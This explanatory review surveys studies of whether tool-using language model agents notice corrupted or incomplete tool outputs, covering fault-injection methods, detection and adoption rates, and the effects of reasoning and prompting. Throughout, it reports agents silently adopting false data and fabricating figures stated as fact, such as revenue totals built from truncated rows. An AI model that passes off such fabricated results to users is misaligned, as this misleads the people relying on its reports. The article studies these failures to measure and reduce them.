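# Can language model agents detect inconsistencies in tool outputs when told to check them?

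## What counts as an inconsistency in a tool output, and what counts as detecting it?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, works on a task by calling external tools and acting on their outputs. The tools include web search, databases, calculators, code interpreters and other language models. Their outputs are sometimes wrong. A search engine may return an outdated page, a database query may return half the rows it should, and a second model may misreport the document it read. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether agents catch such errors and whether telling them to check helps. The results depend a good deal on what each group counted as an error and what it counted as catching one.

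### The agent loop and its errors

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context (the instructions, the user's messages and all earlier tool outputs) and either calls a tool or replies to the user. After a call, the surrounding program adds the tool output to the context and the model chooses again. At each such point, the customer-service agent studied in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) can call one of 16 tools or reply. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes one pass through this loop in symbols. Given a query q, standing instructions s and a set of tools, the model produces a call c. The tool τ returns a payload z = τ(c), and the model generates its response y from q, s, c and z. No step compares z with the world, so a wrong payload enters the response the same way a correct one does.

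An explicit error comes with a message, such as a timeout or "permission denied". A silent error is a well-formed output whose content is wrong or incomplete, with no message attached. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the same distinction between loud and quiet failures. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gives an example of a silent error. A truncated read returned half the rows, and the agent added those up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000.00. The true figure was $48,750.

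Silent errors also occur when nobody has planted them. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used 53,078 recorded outputs, all marked successful, from 427 tools. An automatic detector found error messages in some of these outputs, and elsewhere an empty pair of brackets instead of a list of market data.

### What an output can conflict with

Xu and colleagues call an output incomplete when it is missing evidence, and inconsistent when it is well formed and coherent but conflicts with something outside it, such as the user's stated intent or an earlier output. It helps to broaden "inconsistent" to include conflicts within a single output.

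In an invented example, a user asks an agent how many units an order contains and what it cost. An order lookup returns 40 units at $25 each and a total of $1,200. A second tool reads the warehouse record of the same order and returns 36 units.

The lookup conflicts with itself, since 40 × 25 is 1,000. One multiplication is enough to find the problem, without another source. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) built this sort of fault into flight bookings by moving the return date earlier while leaving the outbound leg visible in the same record.

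The lookup also conflicts with another output, 40 units against 36. He and colleagues produced this kind of conflict too. They blocked a change to a reservation but let the tool return a success status, so only a later look at the reservation would show that nothing had changed.

An output may conflict with the task or the earlier conversation. If the user mentioned an order of three dozen units and the tool returns a different quantity, detecting the conflict takes a small inference, because the number 36 doesn't appear in the user's message. In a retail setting, Xu and colleagues tested conflicts with values stated verbatim and conflicts that require inference. In one test, they swapped a payment identifier whose true value often appeared verbatim earlier in the context. In the other, they changed an order's status, which the user had described only in prose.

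Finally, an output may conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, a tool might return a delivery date of 31 June, but June has only 30 days. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) defines this case as f(q) ≠ f(q; T), where f(q) is the model's answer to a question q from memory and f(q; T) is its answer with the tools T. The paper compares each model's answers when prompted to use only its memory and when prompted to use only tools.

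None of these conflicts shows by itself which side is wrong. In the invented order, the quantity, the price or the total could be wrong, and the warehouse figure doesn't settle which, since 36 × 25 is 900. Two sources also conflict only if they concern the same fact. If the warehouse tool counts only units already shipped, 36 and 40 are compatible. He and colleagues accept an observation as valid counterevidence only if it comes from a source with at least equal authority, concerns the same entity and the same state or request, is unaffected by the experimenters' alteration, and is enough to contradict the claim given what the agent can see.

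### Inconsistent and incorrect

An output can be wrong without being inconsistent. Suppose the order was for 36 units at a total of $900, but the lookup returns 40 units at $25 each and a total of $1,000, and there is no warehouse tool. The returned figures all agree with each other, so the agent can't find the error by rereading its context. It needs outside knowledge or new evidence, such as the invoice.

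An output can also appear inconsistent but be correct. For example, a total of $1,200 for 40 units at $25 each is correct if it includes $200 for freight. A conflict is a reason to investigate further, which sometimes shows that the output is correct.

Many experiments measure how agents respond to wrong tool outputs, but only some of those outputs contradict other information the agent has. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote web search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. They drew their questions from a set that sorts facts by how fast they change. The model's memory may well contain the right answer if the fact never changes, but probably not if it changed last month. An agent that repeats a false answer about the recent fact has been misled, but it has not overlooked a contradiction. The definition that Cheng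 and colleagues use, by contrast, counts any disagreement, including cases in which memory and tool give different answers and both are wrong.

### Which errors matter, and where they come from

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, a study that includes tests with a deliberately broken calculator, gave a formal account of tool errors. Let o be the tool output, o\* the output that a perfect tool would give, and d(o, o\*) the distance between them. An error matters when this distance exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which performance on the task falls:

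d(o, o\*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o\*)

Here ŷ is the final answer and s is the function that scores it. The threshold depends on the task. A household robot sent to fetch a tomato will fail if its object detector labels the tomato an apple, but not if the detector mislabels the bread on the same counter. In the invented order, reporting 40 instead of 36 matters if the user asked for the quantity, but not if they asked whether the parcel has left.

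Sun and colleagues trace a bad output to three possible sources: the tool's input i, the context c and the tool itself, t. If each is close enough to its ideal version, so is the output:

d(i, i\*) < ε_i and d(c, c\*) < ε_c and d(t, t\*) < ε_t ⟹ d(o, o\*) < ε

A faulty input may be a malformed expression, such as "15 x 58" with a letter in place of the multiplication sign, which usually triggers an explicit error. It may also be a well-formed but ambiguous search query, which usually does not. The context is at fault when, for example, a robot has to plan before seeing inside closed cupboards, and the tool is at fault when a search engine's database is incomplete. Sun and colleagues also call the three conditions necessary, which seems too strong because two errors can cancel out.

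The agent never has o\*, so it cannot compute the distance. It has indirect evidence, such as two tools that disagree, an output that changes from one trial to the next, or a low confidence score. Inconsistencies matter in practice because they are visible signs of a distance that the agent cannot measure. Detecting an error is only the first problem that Sun and colleagues list. The agent must then work out which tool failed and why, and choose between repairing the call and switching to another tool.

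### Fault injection

Researchers can know o\* because they introduce the errors themselves. This method, called fault injection, comes from the testing of dependable computer systems. Researchers place a layer of software between the agent and the tool, let the call run, and alter the result before the agent reads it. They can then grade the agent's answer against the original result.

The alterations differ between studies. Kraishan changed numbers by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, always leaving the underlying data intact. Yang and colleagues altered a code interpreter's output by multiplying or dividing every printed number by 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100 in the milder condition and between 101 and 10,000 in the harsher one. They also reversed the sign in half the problems. Kaynar and colleagues ran their agents on a real file system, so a "permission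 denied" message came from the operating system. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) instead corrupts the input by inserting a wrong but valid argument into the call, then compares the result with an unaltered run of the same task.

An agent encounters a planted fault only if it makes the affected tool call, so an agent that rarely uses its tools will look robust if the experimenters count every run. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920, whereas Kaynar and colleagues kept all 2,100 of their faulted runs, including 118 in which the fault never fired. Kraishan also found that two runs of the same task without a fault often ended in different states, so a single clean run is a poor baseline for measuring a fault's effect.

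### From noticing to warning

"Detection" can mean that the agent notices an inconsistency, mentions it in its working text, corrects the answer, or warns the user. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

Noticing is the hardest to observe, because researchers have to infer it from text or behaviour. Kraishan had a judge model read one tool call, its output and the agent's next words, and decide whether the agent had treated the output as a problem. This method counts an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing as not having noticed. On 92 trials the judge agreed with a human coder 85.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect). A finer scheme, which separated acknowledging a problem from explaining it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, and Kraishan bases no claims on it.

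Final answers are easier to grade than the agent's behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues sort answers into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) and honest failures, in which the agent reports that it could not get the data or gives no result. Two judge models agreed on these labels with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.58 when they classified the agent's behaviour. But a grade for the answer doesn't show whether the agent suspected anything. Yang and colleagues record whether the reasoning mentions a conflict, whether the corrupted content reaches the answer and whether the answer carries a warning.

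The type of correction depends on its timing. An agent might give the user a figure of 40 units, then read the warehouse record and retract the figure, which He and colleagues would call revision rather than prevention. If the agent had already issued a refund for 40 units, undoing that refund would be a separate step, which they call repair.

### Four rates

Experimenters measure these events as rates with different denominators. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which corrupted content reaches the final answer, counting only runs in which the agent saw that content. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, for which Yang and colleagues require at least two correct answers in three attempts. This restriction excludes items the model does not know, because relying on a tool for those is its normal use.

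The detection rate is the share of runs in which the agent treats a faulty output as a problem. It means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the agent treats as wrong. An agent that objected to every output would detect every fault. Kraishan therefore had the judge label clean runs the same way as faulted ones.

Suppose the true values for the invented order are 36 units and $900. The experimenters have altered the lookup to show 40 units and $1,200 but left the warehouse record alone. The last row of the table describes a run in which they altered nothing.

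| What the agent does | Detected? | Adopted? | Answer corrected? | User warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that 40 × 25 is not 1,200, then answers "40 units, $1,200" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Answers "36 units, $900" without comment | No, if detection requires words | No | Yes | No |
| Answers that the records give 40 and 36 and asks which is right | Yes | Depends on the grading rule | No | Yes |
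| Clean run: reads 36 units and $900, calls the total suspect | False alarm | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, wrongly |

The first run counts as a success under the detection rate but a failure under the adoption rate. The override rate excludes it, because no model could know the size of the order without looking it up. A run would count as an override if, for example, the model gave 36 × 25 = 900 unaided and then reported 1,200 because an altered calculator returned that number.

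Adopting a false output also doesn't by itself show that an agent disregarded contrary evidence. The wrong total was in view as soon as the lookup returned, but the warehouse figure was in view only if the agent had called the second tool before answering. He and colleagues checked when the contrary evidence appeared in the airline tasks where a tool reported a blocked change as a success. Of the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the false report, the contrary evidence was in view before the agent first used the report in 17, appeared only afterwards in 27, and never appeared in 57.

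## What do agents do with wrong tool outputs when nobody asks them to check?

By default, agents often base their answers on wrong tool outputs. How often depends on the tool, how plausible the error looks and what the agent could have worked out for itself. The average share of wrong outputs that agents accept ranges from about one in eight, for search results that give an unrelated answer, to more than nine in ten, for false reports on documents the agent cannot open. Agents seldom miss explicit errors. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published in 2026.

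### False answers from search, sub-agents and code

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on three tasks (search, summarising and code), each with its own tool. Many were cheaper versions of commercial models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, or open-weight models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run. The search and summarising prompts briefly described the tool and let the agent decide whether to use it, while the code prompt told the agent to use it. No prompt mentioned that a tool might be wrong.

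In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions and could search repeatedly. Yang and colleagues prepared three false answers for each question. The first was plausible because it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. The second was the correct answer to a different question, so the search results gave "11" as the chancellor. The third was made up, such as a politician called Teslan Fengrave or the year 54543.

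In the summarising task, agents summarised three named documents. They could pass each one to a sub-agent, a second language model that reported back in five sentences without supplying the text. One false report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. Other reports kept all the true claims and added a false one. The code task had 300 single calculations, such as one multiplication or one logarithm. The experimenters rescaled the numbers that the code executor printed.

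| Tool | Corruption | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | True claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Numbers rescaled by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
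| Code executor | Numbers rescaled by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as answers that belonged to other questions. This is likely because the invented answers were the right type, so a question about a politician would get an invented politician rather than the number 11.

The search figures partly reflect how thoroughly the experimenters corrupted the results. They rewrote every relevant result and removed any that still contained the correct answer. An agent that searched again would find more pages with the same false answer, so its only evidence against that answer was its own memory. Trusting the web over memory is sensible for a question about a current office-holder, but less so for facts that never change. Yet the override rate was almost the same for unchanging facts (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). Without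 a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that flew on a rocket in 1949 without reaching orbit.

The code task is a cleaner test because an agent can redo a calculation itself. The four OpenAI models solved between 85.2% and 93.6% of the problems without the tool. With the tool, they gave the altered number on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve.

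Agents caught more of the errors that are easy to spot. Under the milder rescaling, they adopted 13.0% of altered additions but 57.1% of altered logarithms. They adopted 14.7% of results whose sign the experimenters had flipped and 56.3% of those that kept their sign. This pattern suggests that agents compare a result with a rough expectation and miss errors when that expectation is vague. This checking doesn't carry over from one tool to another, though. The model Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of altered calculations, the lowest rate of all, but 67.7% of plausible false search answers. The code figures may also be slightly too low as adoption rates, since they count every scheduled run, including any in which the agent never called the tool.

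Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same false content without a tool call, either from the user or in the prompt under the heading "Context". The models adopted false search content about as often or more often this way (75.4% through the tool, 77.4% from the user and 82.7% under the heading). For calculations, adoption fell from 40.2% through the tool to 1.8% from the user and 3.8% under the heading. So these models could reject the wrong numbers, but often didn't when the numbers came from a code executor. The reason is unclear. Yang and colleagues note that the versions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange, and the tool prompt had told the agents to use the executor.

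### Harder tasks and stronger models

The same group repeated the experiment on tasks closer to practical use. On questions that take two to four linked searches to answer, three models adopted the false answer in 58.9% of cases on average, with an override rate of 47.3%. On mathematical word problems with unusually large numbers, seven models had an average adoption rate of 21.5% and an override rate of 21.4%. Adoption by individual models ranged from 1.7% for Gemma 4 12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

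The highest rates came from a reading test. Agents answered four-option questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read, and its report contained one false sentence on the decisive point. Adoption reached 94.7% and the override rate 91.9%. These figures are weaker evidence of misplaced trust than they appear, because an agent that has never seen the text has good reason to defer to a report from one that has. Without the report, the models averaged 40.3% correct, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed independently each time would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of questions, and those questions would count as ones it "knew".

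Errors also compound when a task needs two tools. In 54 problems, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and calculate with that value. They solved more than 98% of the problems when the tool outputs were correct. When both outputs were false, they solved 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if web search did.

Stronger models did only slightly better, if at all. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible false answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of the runs in which they saw it, and their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is wide, from 13.6% to 54.5%.

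The four models also differed in how often they saw the false answer, from 60% of questions for Sonnet 5 to 100% for Grok 4.6. Across all 90 questions, each Claude model adopted the false answer on about 36%, GPT-5.4 on 43% and Grok 4.6 on 49%. These lower figures show how often an agent will pass on a false answer to a user, while the higher ones show how often it adopts a false answer once it has read it.

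### Explicit and silent errors in longer tasks

Kraishan compared explicit and silent errors within the same 24 tasks, taken from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. In each task, a simulated user makes a series of requests. Six models completed 1,920 trials. Some trials had no fault, while in the others one tool call went wrong and all later calls worked normally. Three types of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter name. The fourth silently changed the content of the output.

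Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and silent ones in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the call had succeeded. Agents detected the three explicit errors at rates within half a percentage point of each other, although the errors call for different responses. For example, an agent can retry after a timeout but has to change its plan when a tool disappears. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the output.

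The false alarms matter for reading the 58.8%. If agents would have objected to 26.8% of outputs whatever these contained, the silent corruption itself prompted an objection in about 44% of the remaining trials:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44

The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors. It assumes that false alarms and real detections occur independently, which may not be true, but it shows that the raw figure understates how many errors agents missed.

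Some of the silent errors, however, created no inconsistency for the agent to detect. A fuel level above the tank's capacity contradicts other information in the context, but a price that is 30% too high may not. The 58.8% figure includes both kinds of error. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, because it is based on only 24 tasks.

Kraishan's agents also had some guidance. The standard prompt told them to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which hints that one might. A quarter of the trials also included an instruction to check each result. The headline rates include those trials, but Kraishan found no measurable effect of the instruction on detection.

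Silent corruption did little damage to the simulated environments. Kraishan compared each environment's final state with its final state after a separate, fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched in 63.3% of cases, and runs with silent corruption matched a fault-free run in 60.4%, a difference within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The corruption changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so its effects would appear mainly in what the agent told the user, which this comparison does not measure.

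Detecting a fault did not by itself lead to recovery either. The final state matched in 55.6% of trials in which the agent treated the output as a problem and in 55.7% of trials in which it did not. This comparison combines different faults. Among trials with the same fault, detection was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model used.

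### Truncated data and silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers instead of reactions. They tested four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, using nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. The study counted any wrong value stated as fact as fabrication, even if the agent hadn't invented it.

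Fabrication depended strongly on what the faulty tool returned. When it returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall, in 5.5% of runs, but still did so in 27.2% of runs with truncated data. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it was triggered, for example when the output had only one row.

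The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue instead of $48,750 had correctly added the rows it received, so rereading the numbers or repeating the addition would not have revealed the problem. It would have had to check whether the data were complete, for example by counting the rows in another way.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data on first reading and bases its answer on them without retrying or flagging a problem. Their figures fit poorly with the other possible explanation they discuss, that agents retry a failing call until they run short of steps and then make something up. When errors persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data were truncated or malformed, agents repeated the call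 at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

The retry counts are only indirect evidence that agents accepted the data. Repeating a call returned the same truncated or malformed data, and each task offered another way to find the answer, so an agent that suspected a problem had better options than retrying. Of the 554 runs with at most one repeat, 27.8% ended in fabrication, so in most of them the agent avoided stating a false value.

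A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives more direct support. They changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tasks, the affected tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. The gap was small for Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% and 33%.

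An empty result, like partial data, carries no error message. If agents relied on error messages alone, an empty result should have misled them about as often as partial data did, but it misled them only slightly more often than a denial. Agents therefore do respond to content when it is obviously missing. They have the most trouble when it looks complete enough to use.

### ToolMaze

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Each task chains several simulated tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The benchmark's silent errors, such as a negative stock count, affect either the first call to a tool or every call. In most tasks, the agent can also reach the goal through an alternative tool.

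The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models completed under the standard prompt, which contained no warning about faulty tools.

| Model | No fault | Explicit error, first call only | Silent error, first call only | Silent error, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
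| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

In the column for silent errors on the first call, a second call to the same tool would have returned the correct data, but the agents almost never made one. Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks when the first call failed with an error message and 5.8% when it failed without one, although calling the tool again would have worked in both cases.

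For some models, this reflects default behavior more than ability. Zhu and colleagues also used a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. With silent errors on the first call, this prompt raised success from 6.8% to 43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.8% to 27.8% for Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax M2.7 did not improve. Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones.

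Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 4.9 points in recovery from faults, compared with 17.9 points in success without faults. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only six models, and they come from several developers and differ in much besides size.

The ToolMaze figures may be too low. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused the benchmark and corrected a flaw in its agent loop. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the loop ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the context, so the model later saw the other calls in its history as if they had run. This flaw could also affect runs without faults, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 77% to 6%.

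### Does reasoning help?

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and reasoning models do so at length. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps them notice bad data, partly because the studies compared different things.

Kaynar and colleagues reran their experiment without the written reasoning, so that the agents issued actions directly. Fabrication rose for every model, from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%, so honest failures fell from 37.1% to about 29%. In this experiment, reasoning mainly led agents to admit failure where they would otherwise have stated a false value.

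Yang and colleagues compared the thinking and non-thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. Thinking lowered adoption of plausible false search answers from 75.7% to 57.7% in the larger model and from 81.9% to 63.1% in the smaller one. With the milder corruption of calculations, adoption fell from 37.9% to 19.2% in the larger model and from 52.2% to 39.4% in the smaller one. Thinking helped less with sub-agent reports. On documents the models already knew about, the thinking versions were slightly more likely to give up a correct answer.

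By contrast, Kraishan found that reasoning models treated faults as problems less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. The comparison covered the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, using the same tasks and faults for both versions. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered about as often as the non-reasoning models. The difference in detection was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. It was statistically unclear for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as plain text that never ran.

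These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kraishan's comparison covers all four faults, three of which came with an error message, so it is weak evidence about silent errors. Because Kraishan infers detection from the agent's words, a model that discards a suspicious value without saying so and tries something else counts as having missed the problem. The same model would score well in the other two studies, which graded the final answer. This could explain why thinking made Qwen models less likely to adopt false content in one study and less likely to mention a problem in another.

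The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same agents, which isolates its effect fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, one of Kraishan's pairs, differ in their training as well as in how much they reason before acting. The results moderately support the view that reasoning reduces false final answers, but give no support to the view that a reasoning model will more often tell the user that a tool has failed.

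### Comparing the studies, and the models they leave out

The headline rates are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues corrupted every relevant output, whereas Kraishan corrupted one call per run. After a single fault, an agent may recover by luck. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, notes that an ordinary retry can return clean data even if the agent was not trying to verify anything. It therefore records separately whether an agent used the corrupted data without checking, used it after checking, or recovered.

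*RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, notes that agents also encounter faults at different moments. Two agents may therefore read the same wrong value with different information already in their context, and one may have much better reason to doubt it. This partly explains the differences between models in these studies.

The largest gap in the evidence is on the newest models. The studies by Yang, Kraishan, Kaynar and Zhu and their co-authors tested no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.5 and no Anthropic model later than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade answers, and Yang and colleagues used versions of GPT-5.6 to write false tool outputs, but neither group tested these models as agents. *Outcome Monitors* tested three more models, Qwen 3.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M3, on ToolMaze's silent faults, with extended reasoning switched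 off.

The four studies gave each of the stronger models they included only one set of tests. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered the 90 search questions, and GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the ToolMaze tests. None of these seven models was tested on the truncated files that misled Kaynar's agents or the altered calculations that misled Yang's agents.

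## How well can a model judge a single tool output when that is its only task?

Models judge a tool output better when judging is their whole task than when they also have to produce an answer from it. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 with a broken calculator. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows in detail which errors a model can spot in a single number. Recent tests have found parts of the same pattern and show how much the result depends on the kind of output and how the question is asked.

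### Answering with a broken calculator

Sun and colleagues generated 300 equations, each with three random integers and two operations from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The integers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easy equations and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the hardest. The prompt asked for the answer and told the model to refer to a calculator result printed below the question. To simulate a broken calculator, they altered that result in one of three ways. If the right answer was 25, the prompt might show 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a shifted magnitude) or −25 (a flipped sign).

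Without a calculator, GPT-3.5 solved 61.0% of the equations when asked directly, 79.7% when it reasoned step by step, and 85.3% when it also saw five worked examples. A correct calculator result raised its accuracy to 98.7%, while an altered one lowered it to 22.7%, which is 62.6 points below its best unaided score. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 13.7 points and Gemini 1.5's by 6.6. Models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Only GPT-4 and Gemini largely resisted one type of error, the flipped sign.

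Sun and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify the output. The second added a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the disclaimer. The third was a checklist for whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits were correct. The table shows the percentage of equations each model answered correctly when it reasoned step by step.

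| Model | No calculator | Broken, plain prompt | Broken, disclaimer | Broken, confidence score | Broken, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 52 | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 76 | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Both models ended up about as accurate as they were without a calculator, which suggests that the disclaimer mainly led them to work out the answer themselves. Command-R+ and Gemini did better than they had without a calculator, perhaps because an altered result still contains information. For example, a result with one wrong digit has the right length and sign.

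The confidence score and the checklist rarely did much better than the disclaimer, although both gave the model extra help. A calculator has no confidence score, so Sun and colleagues computed one from the difference between the altered result and the true one, which a real tool could not do. The checklist named the same alterations they had made. Worked examples had uneven effects. With the plain prompt, they raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 87% but lowered Command-R from 29% to 11%.

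The models in this experiment read the calculator's result in the prompt instead of calling the calculator themselves. This may matter a good deal, since the newer models that Yang and colleagues tested accepted altered calculations far more readily from a tool call than from the prompt.

### Accepting or rejecting a result

In the second experiment, the same five models did not have to give an answer and only had to accept or reject each of the 300 altered results and 300 correct ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares the two tasks under the plain prompt, without step-by-step reasoning.

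| Model | Correct answers with a broken calculator | Accuracy at accepting or rejecting | Wrong results rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| Command-R | 16% | 62% | 24% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 92% | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If a model rejects a share r of the wrong results and accepts a share a of the correct ones, its accuracy is (r + a)/2, because the two sets are the same size. Since a cannot exceed 100%, r must be at least twice the accuracy minus 100%. GPT-3.5 rejected at least 58% of the wrong results, but solved only 23% of the same equations correctly when it had to answer them itself. For Gemini, the two figures do not show a clear difference.

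Rejecting an answer is easier than calculating one because it takes only one reason why the number cannot be right, whereas a correct answer needs every digit to be right. Sun and colleagues give the example of 120 × 131. Both factors lie between 100 and 200, so the product must lie between 10,000 and 40,000. It must also end in zero. An output of 157,200 is too large, −15,720 has the wrong sign, and 15,723 has the wrong last digit. Someone could reject all three without knowing that the product is 15,720. But an output of 15,420 passes all these tests, and finding that error takes something close to the full multiplication.

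A model can reject an answer that it cannot compute. GPT-4, Gemini and Command-R+ detected most of the errors even in equations that they had not solved under any prompt without a calculator.

The answering task may also be harder because a model that copies a wrong number into its reasoning then has to correct its own text, whereas a model that only judges the calculator's result is checking outside text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same errors in their own output and in outside text. The models missed many errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%.

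Under the plain prompt, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly erred by accepting wrong results. When the prompt included a disclaimer, they rejected many correct ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy at accepting or rejecting results from 70% to 67%, although it had raised the model's score on the answering task by 35 points. The disclaimer made GPT-3.5 reject more results without making it better at telling wrong ones from right ones. This problem didn't lower the answering scores because every calculator result behind them was wrong, so distrust always helped. In ordinary use most outputs are correct, so false alarms do more harm. The larger models accepted wrong results about as often as they rejected correct ones.

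Step-by-step reasoning also helped less here than in the answering task. It raised GPT-4's accuracy under the plain prompt from 92% to 96%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 79% to 70% and Command-R+'s from 83% to 73%. In most of the errors, the model miscopied the equation and so rejected a correct result. For instance, a model that turns 9 × (20 + 7) into 9 × (20 + 1) gets 189 and rejects the correct result, 243. Sun and colleagues suggest having the model first work out its own answer, then compare it with the tool's in a second call.

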